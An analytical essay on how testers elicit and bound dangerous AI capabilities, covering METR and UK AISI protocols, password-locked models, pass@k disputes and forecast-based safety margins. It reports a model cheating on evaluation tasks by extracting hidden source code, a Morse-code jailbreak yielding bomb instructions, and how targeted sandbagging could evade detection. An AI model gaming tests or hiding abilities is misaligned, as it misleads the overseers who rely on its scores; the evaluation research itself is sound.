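Testers have since adopted several parts of the procedure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as guidance for outside testers. The guidance recommends a small exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, a tuning set with 70–80% of the tasks, and an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%. These shares are a rule of thumb, since the number of tasks matters more than the percentage. The Network calls tuning on the tasks used for the final score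 one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also tells testers to sort failures systematically and to record what they changed in each round, why, and how the score changed.

The Network does not say when tuning is complete. Its guidance also does not cover tests of agents, and refers readers to METR's example protocol and other documents for those. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers agents as well, and tells researchers to fix "egregious failures" and exhaust the prompting techniques that could help. That resembles the first half of METR's stopping rule, but the protocol has no equivalent of the top five. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. If so, a fixed number of repairs is unlikely to mean the same thing for every model.

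METR's later evaluations rely partly on information from developers. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and its answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not missed any relevant tools or elicitation techniques. This is sensible because an outside tester can't know about unpublished methods, but it means that the company being tested supplies part of the evidence that the testers did enough.

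Testers can check whether their scaffold is limiting a model by trying someone else's. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with the specialised programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Neither agent appeared to do better than the default scaffolds, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of the default scaffolds is a very simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. A more specialised scaffold apparently added little for these models and tasks, but on ARC-AGI-3 a change of scaffold raised a newer model's score by 37 points.

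Deciding how to count the runs has been at least as hard as improving the scaffold. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. But the model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
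|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. None of the ways of handling these runs is obviously right. When a model exploits a flaw in the test, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. If testers discard the run, they may lose the tasks that are most informative about the model's limits, as METR did with several of the longest ones.

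### Password-locked models

Even if testers follow a procedure perfectly, it may simply be bad at finding hidden abilities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) expresses this with two probabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a procedure draws out harmful behaviour from a model that has the capability, and *q*₀ the chance that it appears to do so with a model that lacks it. If the procedure finds nothing, the odds that the model has the capability change by a factor of

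(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

Suppose the procedure never gives a false alarm, so *q*₀ = 0. If *q*₁ is 0.9, a failed attempt divides the odds that the model has the capability by ten. If *q*₁ is 0.5, it only halves them, and if *q*₁ equals *q*₀, the testers have learned nothing. To estimate *q*₁, they need a positive control, a model they already know has the capability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built controls of this kind to test how well fine-tuning measures capability. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password to show how much there was to recover.

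They used four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Fine-tuning on a single high-quality demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a complete solution.

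After fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one locked area, the models usually improved in other locked areas too, even when each area had its own password. This is encouraging for testers, who may have good demonstrations for only part of what they want to measure. But demonstrations from an area that had never been locked were much less effective.

Fine-tuning worked less well with poor demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often scored far lower than they did with the password, however many examples were used. For explanations of code errors, the models scored far lower than with the password even after training on the reference answers, probably because they could not imitate those answers well.

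Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding the model whenever it produced a correct answer. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors, as long as the model's visible answers were already good enough. It did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at the task, so the training had almost no correct answers to reward.

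These failures matter for dangerous-capability evaluations because a model may be able to do something that no available expert can, and then nobody can write good demonstrations of it. Greenblatt and colleagues make a related criticism of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Their results with Llama suggest that this could miss some of the newer model's ability. Reinforcement learning may help with hacking tasks, where software can check whether an attack worked, but it is harder to use for biological tasks that require a laboratory.

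An artificial lock may also be easier to open than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of their locks to models that were already trained, and other research had found that such fine-tuning makes only superficial changes. They therefore trained tiny models from scratch with the lock in place, on the artificial task of applying simple functions to numbers. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, though still not much. Real models may hide abilities in more complicated ways, and their ordinary answers may contain less that reinforcement learning can reward. A model might also underperform deliberately, although METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after an AI reviewed the model's reasoning.

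The experiments also cover only abilities that the right prompt could reveal, so they cannot measure how much a tool, a scaffold or extensive further training would add. Even so, testers can use them to identify bad methods. If a method can't recover an ability that the testers hid themselves, its failure to find a dangerous ability in a new model is weak evidence of safety. METR recommends this check but does not require it.

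### How much effort is enough

Testers can use METR's rule to judge when they have dealt with the obvious problems, but an attacker may keep going. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives an example of a method that testers missed. After one AI system's release, researchers discovered that it consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code.

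Shah and colleagues consider one possible boundary: putting in more "quality-weighted" effort than a threat actor probably would. They don't say how to weight effort. Suppose an expert's week counts as three amateur weeks, and a developer assigns 20 experts for six weeks. That is equivalent to 360 amateur weeks. Four amateurs working for a year would put in 208, so the developer has done more. But a state that assigned 200 experts for a year would put in the equivalent of 31,200, almost 90 times as much as the developer.

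The proposal is therefore workable for only some threats. It may also require too little effort from testers, unless the developer counts public scaffolds and other people's research as part of the attackers' effort, or at least gives its testers the same tools.

Shah and colleagues, by contrast, think that exceeding an attacker's effort is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources for improving safety. They don't explain why, but judging by the invented failure log, they might be right. Fixing refusals and a software bug takes little time and removes many of the failures, while gaining the last few points could take months that the same people might otherwise spend on safeguards. More elicitation also won't change the decision if a model has already crossed the capability threshold.

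Their objection is weaker when a model scores just below the threshold. At 42%, the invented model is only eight points short of requiring stronger safeguards, and the testers have not tried to fix two common types of failure. Another month of work could well change the decision. The alternative is to apply the safeguards anyway, which might cost less. It seems more sensible for testers to base their effort on how likely it is to change the decision than to match every attacker hour for hour. Shah and colleagues leave open how much effort is right.

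Alternatively, testers can do less work and estimate what an attacker could achieve with more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer's policy that testers should extrapolate from their own resources to those of the attackers the developer has in mind. The review gives the policy 75% on this criterion, but asks for details of the resources those attackers are assumed to have and the amount of computation the developer uses for fine-tuning. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the extrapolation is reasonable. UK AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computation. A developer could use the same distinctions to report a separate score for each kind of attacker.

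A developer needs to publish what it did to elicit a capability, however much effort it chose to spend. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that does not include how testers elicited them "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". A regulator could learn very little about the invented model from "42%" alone. It would also need to know the token budget, the scaffold and the fine-tuning data, and that the testers stopped with 16 development-set failures that nobody had tried to fix.

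## Whether capability ever becomes stable enough to assess

Even a regulator who knows exactly how testers obtained a score doesn't know how long it will remain a good guide. If a model's capability stopped changing at some point, testers could wait for that point, test once and rely on the result afterwards. To recognise that point, they would need a stabilisation condition, and at least five are worth considering. In the table, *T* is again the best score the testers obtained, and *R*(*a*, *t*) is the best score that actor *a* could obtain at time *t*.

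| Condition | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Everyone who uses the model uses the weights the testers used | Compare the weights in service with the tested copy |
| Plateau | Doubling the testers' effort raises *T* by less than a set amount | Record *T* after each doubling |
| Bounded actor | For a named actor, *R*(*a*, *t*) − *T* is below a set amount | Let a stronger team stand in for the actor |
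| Small expected gain | Over a set period, *R*(*a*, *t*) will on average exceed *T* by less than the safety margin | Forecast the gain, and check the forecast when the period ends |
| Elicitation only | Post-training makes existing behaviour more reliable but adds none | Check whether the model could already solve, in many attempts, everything it solves after training |

Each condition fails in some realistic case.

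### Frozen weights

Frozen weights are the easiest condition to check. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the version in service. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers could meet this condition for years. Once other people hold copies, nobody can check that every copy is unchanged, because any holder may have fine-tuned theirs.

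But a model's test results depend on more than its weights. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, which together give every possible next token a score. They count everything else as "background conditions", including the prompt, the scaffold and the rule for choosing a token from those scores. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. How well he does on a given day depends on the lighting and on how long he may look at each vase. Similarly, a model with frozen weights may do better on a later test because someone has improved its prompt or scaffold.

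*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) changed only the rule for choosing tokens, using extra computation to favour complete answers to which the model already assigns high probability. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, a pretrained model sampled this way scored almost as well on a single attempt as the same model after reinforcement learning. It scored better on some tasks unlike those used in the reinforcement learning. A developer who had frozen the pretrained weights and tested them with ordinary sampling would have missed a gain nearly as large as the one from reinforcement learning.

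Harding and Sharadin suggest treating anything that stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model. They also suggest that adding a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model. Under that rule, a developer could test the weights and scaffold together and freeze both. This works for an app in which the developer controls everything except the user's message, but not for an API, because customers build their own scaffolds.

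### A plateau

If methods keep changing, testers might at least keep refining them until further changes stop helping. Suppose the testers of the hypothetical model do this by doubling the time they spend on prompts and tools.

| Weeks of work | Score | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | |
| 2 | 28% | 8 points |
| 4 | 32% | 4 points |
| 8 | 34% | 2 points |

Each doubling raises the score by half as much as the one before. If that continues, the remaining doublings will add one point, then half a point, and so on, for a total of two points, so the score will never pass 36%. That is 14 points below the capability threshold.

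Then somebody tries a new kind of method. They train a second model to judge unfinished attacks, so that the agent can resume the most promising one. After a week, the agent scores 45%.

The testers measured correctly. Their curve showed how much they could still gain from prompts and tools, and it may have been right about that. Call those methods family *F* and the new search methods family *G*. Then

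best score with either family = the larger of (best score in *F*, best score in *G*).

The testers had learned that the best score in *F* was about 36%, so the best score overall was at least that high. But the best score in *G* could still be anything up to 100%. They could learn something about *G* from the curve for *F* only if the same obstacle limited both families. If the model fails because it misunderstands how a program uses memory, search may help no more than a better prompt. But if it fails because it commits too early to a bad plan, search fixes that almost by definition, even though there may be no prompt that does.

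The new family has its own curve. If the next doubling of effort adds four points and later gains halve as before, the score will rise from 45% to 49%, then 51%, and level off at about 53%. The second doubling takes the model past the 50% capability threshold, although the first curve seemed to level off 14 points below it.

Capability within a single family can also seem to plateau when more training would still raise it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), accuracy appeared to level off at 30.0%. It rose to 40.8% after the researchers restarted training from that point and ran it for another 2,000 steps, keeping the size of the adjustments to the weights constant. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes much longer reinforcement learning on a small model that had already been through post-training. Its scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.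 The training included several changes to keep it from stalling, so more effort and a new method are hard to tell apart in practice.

In some areas, capability does not plateau. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points.

A plateau is still useful to testers because it shows that more of the same work isn't worth doing. It is better evidence about the model if several very different families of methods level off at about the same score for the same reason. Even then, a new family of methods could raise the score.

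### A named actor and a stand-in

Testers may not need to set an upper limit on what every method could achieve, even if they can't. A criminal group can use only the methods it can find and afford, so testers could name the group and try to show that it would not do much better than the testers did.

Redwood Research uses the term "bounding adversaries" for people or models at least as dangerous as those they stand in for. The 100 contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists are an example. Whether a human team is at least as dangerous depends on how its labour and skill compare with those of the people it stands in for.

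Suppose the testers of the invented model stop at 34% and will accept a gap of up to five points. The customer who can only send requests could reach 30%, a gap of −4 points, so the condition holds. The group with a downloaded copy could reach 55%, a gap of 21 points, so the condition fails.

The comparison is less reliable if skilled people wouldn't think of the best way to use a model. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An amateur could stumble on a strategy that suits the model but that a large team missed.

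The adversary may also be the model itself, if something in real use unlocks dangerous behaviour that it didn't show in the test. Redwood Research suggests testing a pessimistic version of the model instead, such as one fine-tuned to do the dangerous task as well as it can. This can still miss deliberate underperformance. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model deliberately underperforms only at colluding with other AI systems, and collusion is one of the test tasks, the developer won't detect this because training wouldn't have corrected it. Redwood Research judged the models of the time too weak for such targeted sandbagging, but a developer would have to check this again for each new model.

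Even with a good stand-in, the bound applies only to methods known at the time of the test. If someone publishes the new search method a month later, customers can reach 45%. *T* is still 34%, so the gap is 11 points and the condition no longer holds.

Redwood Research replies that developers should forecast improvements and monitor them. The developer divides time into short periods in which conditions barely change, evaluates the model for the conditions of one period, and repeats the evaluation when scaffolds and training methods have advanced. The contractors can read the same published research as the terrorists, so they should stay ahead from one period to the next. This is persuasive as long as the developer still employs the contractors to repeat the evaluation, because last year's score doesn't reflect methods published since then.

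The length of a period depends on how fast the gap grows. If customers' best score rises from 30% by one point a month, it will reach 39% and use up the five-point allowance after nine months, so the developer should retest by then. A single jump from 30% to 45% would exceed the allowance immediately, however carefully the developer had estimated the monthly rate.

### A small expected gain

A developer could include such jumps in its forecast and ask only that the expected gain be smaller than the safety margin. At 34%, the invented model has a margin of 16 points. Suppose forecasters think that over the next six months there is a 90% chance that actors will beat the testers' score by four points and a 10% chance that a new kind of method will let them beat it by 30. The expected gain is

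0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 points.

This is well below 16, so the condition holds, but the score still has a one in ten chance of reaching 64%, far above the capability threshold. An average is the wrong measure to use when one large jump would cause most of the harm.

A better version limits the chance that the gain will exceed the margin, say to 1%. The forecast above would rightly fail this condition. But evidence for a figure as low as 1% is hard to get. If researchers watched *n* independent periods without seeing a large jump, they could be 95% confident that the chance of one in any given period is below roughly 3/*n*. Getting that bound down to 1% would take 300 periods, or 150 years of six-month forecasts. Following many models at once would help less than it seems, because one new method can raise all their scores in the same month. In practice, the forecast would depend mostly on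 the forecasters' judgement.

The length of the forecast period matters as much as the size of the margin. If the 10% chance recurs independently every six months, the chance of at least one such jump is 19% after a year and 65% after five. A developer who can withdraw the model needs a forecast only until the next test, while one who publishes the weights needs a forecast for as long as anybody might use them.

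### Elicitation and creation

If post-training only made a model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do, testers would not need to forecast the effects of later training. They could let the model try each task several hundred times and count the tasks it solved at least once. Later training could raise the model's usual score toward that count but not above it.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, by Yuhao Li and Shengchao Liu, explains why this might be true. In a common form of reinforcement learning, an algorithm rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, the reference model. It looks for the distribution of answers *q* that maximises

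average reward − *β* × KL(*q* ‖ *p*₀).

Here *p*₀ is the reference model's distribution of answers, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far *q* has moved from it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Li and Liu call this a free-energy view, because in physics free energy strikes a similar balance between energy and entropy. The best solution gives each answer *y* the probability

*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

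where *r*(*y*) is the reward for the answer and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training multiplies the probabilities the model already had.

Suppose the invented model produces a working attack once in 1,000 attempts, and a working attack earns a reward of 1 while anything else earns 0. With *β* = 0.5, the odds of a working attack rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7, and the model still succeeds less than 1% of the time. With *β* = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and the model succeeds 96% of the time, although it could have produced every one of those attacks before. Li and Liu call this capability elicitation. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the reward.

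That last case rarely arises in the strict sense, because language models give nearly every string of tokens at least a tiny probability. Li and Liu therefore define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. This set includes common behaviours and rare ones that appear after many attempts. Other behaviours lie behind "barriers", because reaching them would take a long series of unlikely steps. To cross a barrier, a developer has to change how the model arrives at its answers, for instance with a search that saves promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in new information. Li and Liu use the term "capability creation" for training that makes such behaviour reachable.

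The distinction is clear in theory, but it doesn't give testers a condition that holds regardless of budget. Li and Liu say that accessible support depends on the sampling method, how answers are judged and the computation available, and that there is no unique way to estimate it. A behaviour that doesn't appear in 100 attempts may appear in a million.

Even if post-training only elicited capabilities a model already had, it could still change how reliably the model used them. An attacker gains a great deal when a model goes from succeeding once in 1,000 attempts to 96 times in 100, especially if the first failed attempt alerts the victim.

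### The pass@k dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether such a ceiling exists. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which software checked the answers. Their measure was pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

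1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 1% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 63% after 100 attempts and 92% after 256. Testing with many attempts therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model find correct solutions more often but adds no fundamentally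 new reasoning, and even leaves it unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

If they are right, testers could measure pass@256 at an early checkpoint and treat it as a rough ceiling for later reinforcement learning of the same kind. Testers would also have a reason to distrust single-attempt scores. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and with each one the trained model's single-attempt score was still more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. A better algorithm could close much of that gap without creating any new ability.

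Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that pass@*k* rewards lucky guesses, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They found that the original model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved. Wen and colleagues checked on a larger scale, with another AI model as the judge, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its original version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

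Wen and colleagues also explain how training that rewards only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Sound attempts score 0.49 above this on average and flawed ones 0.21 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument is convincing, but it assumes a model that already reasons soundly some of the time, so it explains how training elicits good reasoning better than it explains how training could create it.

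The objection also matters less for hacking than for mathematics, because an attack that gets into a network has succeeded even if the reasoning behind it was muddled. Yue and colleagues similarly point out that a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every automatic check, and the original models overtook the trained ones in programming too.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises the separate problem that pass@*k* ignores reliability. One model might solve each of 100 tasks 10% of the time, while another always solves the same ten and never solves the rest. Both average 10% on a single attempt, but at *k* = 256 the first scores practically 100% and the second still scores 10%. The paper proposes Cover@*τ*, the share of tasks that a model solves with a success rate of at least *τ*. At *τ* = 80%, the first model scores zero and the second 10%. The right measure depends on the attacker, since one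 with unlimited attempts against a practice copy of the target would prefer the first model, while one with a single chance would prefer the second.

Later experiments give some support to both sides. The researchers who restarted training from an apparent plateau also took 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that short training mainly brings out abilities the model already had, but that longer training can modestly improve its reasoning if there is room for improvement.

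Results for agents matter more for dangerous-capability evaluations. Agents take many steps and see the result of each, and repeated sampling can't fully replace this interaction, because an agent's fifth command may depend on what it learned from the first four. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai and Shao, 2026) therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction. On tasks that required tools, the RL-trained agent's lead over the original model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. When Zhai and Shao instead fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from the same data, it could solve fewer of these tasks than before. They attribute the RL-trained agent's gain to its own exploration.

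*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the limits of the original models remain "largely unbreached". It attributes this to the huge number of possible actions, the rarity of rewards and models learning mostly from their own attempts. Zhai and Shao's result should count for more on tool use, because they measured the effect directly, whereas this paper makes a general judgement about the field. Yue and colleagues themselves had suggested that interaction over many rounds might lead to new abilities.

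Researchers disagree much less about training that brings in outside information, such as distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its original version no matter how many attempts both had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a mixed method that uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds help from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families.

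Post-training can therefore add new capabilities as well as elicit existing ones. Short reinforcement learning on mathematics may mostly elicit, but a model can gain new capabilities by learning from a stronger teacher, and some agents probably gain them in post-training too. Developers release stronger models every year, so more teachers become available after a model is tested. An attacker with access to a stronger model might use it for the attack, in which case the older model adds little risk. But the stronger model might refuse to help with an attack and still solve harmless exercises that teach the older model the same skills.

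### A condition with an actor, a budget and a period

All five conditions fail because something that affects the result is missing or changes after the test. A condition that might hold is that a particular actor with a particular budget will not get the model to score above a certain level before a certain date. For the invented model, the condition could be: "Until 1 March 2027, no customer who can only send requests and spends at most $1,000 per task will get the model to score above 45%."

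This statement has to include the actor, because a group with a downloaded copy could already reach 55%. It also has to include the date, because somebody may publish a better method, and the budget, because almost anything is possible without one. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce the right answer. An actor with unlimited computation could also keep training until nothing of the original model was left. Harding and Sharadin see only a difference of degree between fine-tuning a model and using its weights as the starting point for a new one.

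The strongest objection to all these qualifications is that a fact doesn't depend on how people find it out. The melting point of tungsten, for example, doesn't depend on who measures it, with what equipment or in which year. Harding and Sharadin draw a similar distinction between competence and performance. Someone who can recognise a Ming vase still has that ability in a dark room, even though he performs badly there.

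In simplified form, their definition is that a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. "Trying" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the model has a mind. A model is trying to add two numbers if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. A model told to answer "57" to every question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it isn't trying to add.

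The definition doesn't specify an actor or a date, and "some set of background conditions" includes conditions that nobody has discovered yet. Under this definition, a frozen model's capability would have been stable since its training ended. The search method that raised the invented model's score to 45% would have revealed an ability the model already had, just as a password reveals the hidden ability of a password-locked model. *Reasoning with Sampling* describes its result similarly, as a sign that existing models are more capable than ordinary sampling shows.

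This definition works well when a model succeeds, since later research can't undo a success. But a developer who wants to avoid safeguards has to show that the model lacks the ability, and the definition makes that impossible because testers would have to rule out every possible set of background conditions. In Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure, testers try several sets of conditions and conclude that the ability is absent if none of them works. The testers who stopped at 34% did the same after trying prompts and tools for eight weeks, but they hadn't thought of the conditions that mattered.

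The details of the definition also reintroduce the question of resources. Harding and Sharadin require success to be reliable, but they accept that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be a concern, so someone has to choose a threshold for reliability. They also have to exclude conditions that make success trivial, such as a prompt that contains the complete answer. Their requirement that the model must be trying deals with that case, but a scaffold that supplies half the plan is harder to classify. They suggest that the computation needed to fine-tune a model for a task could indicate how hard the capability is to elicit. This is sensible, but it also means deciding how much computation to allow.

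Fine-tuning creates the most serious difficulty. For Harding and Sharadin, a fine-tuned model is a new model. The tested model might therefore never be able to carry out a certain attack, even though anyone with a copy can fine-tune it into a model that can. A regulator wants to know what people can do with the model, which Harding and Sharadin treat as a separate question and leave for other work.

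They do offer a more practical notion, the ability a model has in a particular deployment. You can have the general ability to break vases but be unable to break one wrapped in enough bubble wrap. Similarly, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text but can't produce it for users. This claim is again conditional, and it suits an API well because the developer controls the filter, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove it.

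If a model is weak enough, a regulator can conclude with little risk that it lacks a dangerous capability, without considering who might use it or when. For example, if a tiny model scores zero on a set of cyberattack tasks, an actor could raise its score to 50% only by supplying nearly all of the ability through tools or further training, and could do almost as well without the model. The invented model is much more capable, scoring 34% or 45% against a threshold of 50%. Its developer can defend a limited claim that covers its customers until the next test, but publishing the weights would require defending one that covers everyone indefinitely.

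## Safety margins and forecasts of later gains

To defend a claim that lasts until the next test, a developer has to estimate how far the score could rise in the meantime. A simple rule is that

measured score + upper estimate of later gain < capability threshold.

The safety margin then has to be larger than any reasonably likely gain. Davidson and colleagues suggest an equivalent precaution, a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one that currently seems hazardous. If the upper estimate of the gain is 13 points, adding 13 points to the score has the same effect as starting safeguards at 37% instead of 50%.

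The upper estimate is the hard part. METR has outlined quantitative research that could inform it, and other researchers have tried several ways of forecasting capabilities.

### A margin that lasts three months

The invented model scores 34%, and the threshold is 50%. Suppose comparable models gained 12 points on average in the six months after their tests, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If such gains follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. The upper estimate for six months is therefore

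34 + 12 + 1.645 × 6 = 55.9%,

which is above the threshold. The developer can't rely on the result for six months.

For a shorter period, the developer has to assume something about how gains build up. If each month's gain is independent of the others and has the same distribution, the mean grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation grows with its square root. Over three months, the mean is 6 points and the standard deviation is 6/√2, or 4.24, so the upper estimate is

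34 + 6 + 1.645 × 4.24 = 47.0%.

| Months after the test | Expected score | Upper estimate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 38% | 43.7% |
| 3 | 40% | 47.0% |
| 4 | 42% | 50.1% |
| 6 | 46% | 55.9% |

The assessment holds for three months and fails just before four.

This calculation treats the 34% as exact. If the test had only 100 tasks, the score has a standard error of about 4.7 points, and including it raises the three-month estimate to 50.5%, which is too high. With 400 tasks the estimate is 48.0%, so a longer test could save the developer an early retest. (The 6 points may already include some of this error, because the comparable models' gains also come from tests.)

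If the figures come from only five comparable models, the developer is less sure of both the mean and the standard deviation, so the upper estimate rises to about 60% at six months and 49.5% at three months.

The square-root assumption may also be wrong. A model that improves quickly in one month may well keep improving quickly, perhaps because many people are working on it. In that case, the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to time. The square-root assumption then overstates it for periods shorter than six months, which errs on the side of caution, but understates it for longer ones. Scaling a six-month estimate down to three months is therefore much less risky than scaling it up to two years.

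A comparable model must also have started from a similar score. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A model that went from 10% to 22% gained 12 points and multiplied its odds of success by about 2.5. The same improvement in odds would take the invented model from 34% to 57%. A developer who added 12 points instead would forecast 46%, seriously underestimating the gain.

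### When a new kind of method appears

In the earlier example, a new search method raised the invented model's score from 34% to 45% in a week and to 51% after four weeks. Under the assumptions above, a month's gain has a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2.4. A gain of 17 points would be about six standard deviations above the mean, so it should almost never happen.

The calculation fails because a breakthrough has a different cause from an ordinary month's gain. If nobody found a breakthrough method while the comparable models were being observed, those models' gains can't be used to estimate its size.

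A developer could add the chance of a breakthrough separately. The earlier forecast gave a 10% chance every six months that a new method will let actors beat the testers' score by 30 points, which is about 5% over three months. Ordinary gains add about a 1% chance that the score will cross the threshold. The total is about 6%, so the assessment no longer meets the 95% standard even for three months. For two months the total is about 3.5%, which is acceptable.

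One guess about breakthroughs has shortened the time the assessment remains valid by a month or more, and the developer has little data to check that guess.

### What a forecast would have to supply

The 12-point average was invented, and a real developer would have to estimate it. They could use the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses the effect of an enhancement as an equivalent multiple of training compute. Suppose that, near the invented model's score, ten times as much training compute would add 20 points. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of *g* then adds 20 × log₁₀(*g*) points, which is 14 points if *g* is 5 and 26 points if *g* is 20. These gains would bring the model to 48% and 60% respectively, on opposite sides of the threshold, and Davidson and colleagues found gains of both sizes among ordinary enhancements.

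The gain also depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimate the compute-equivalent gain from the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. They put it at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many others. An average of such figures is a poor guide to gains on cyberattack tasks.

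Eli and Joel, working with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI models, tried to turn these gains into a trend over time. They wanted to use it in risk assessments for openly released or stolen models. They arrived at "very rough estimates" and concluded that the data were insufficient. They thought the most important gaps were how well different enhancements combine and how much they help on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities. Until those gaps are filled, developers shouldn't base release decisions on compute-equivalent forecasts.

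### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Other methods have done better in tests, but they mostly predict something else. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the scores of 77 public models on standard benchmarks. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others. Three measures that combine these scores account for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general capability, accounts for nearly 80% by itself.

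They then predicted a model's score on a harder task from those three measures:

predicted score = *h* × σ(*β* · *c* + *α*).

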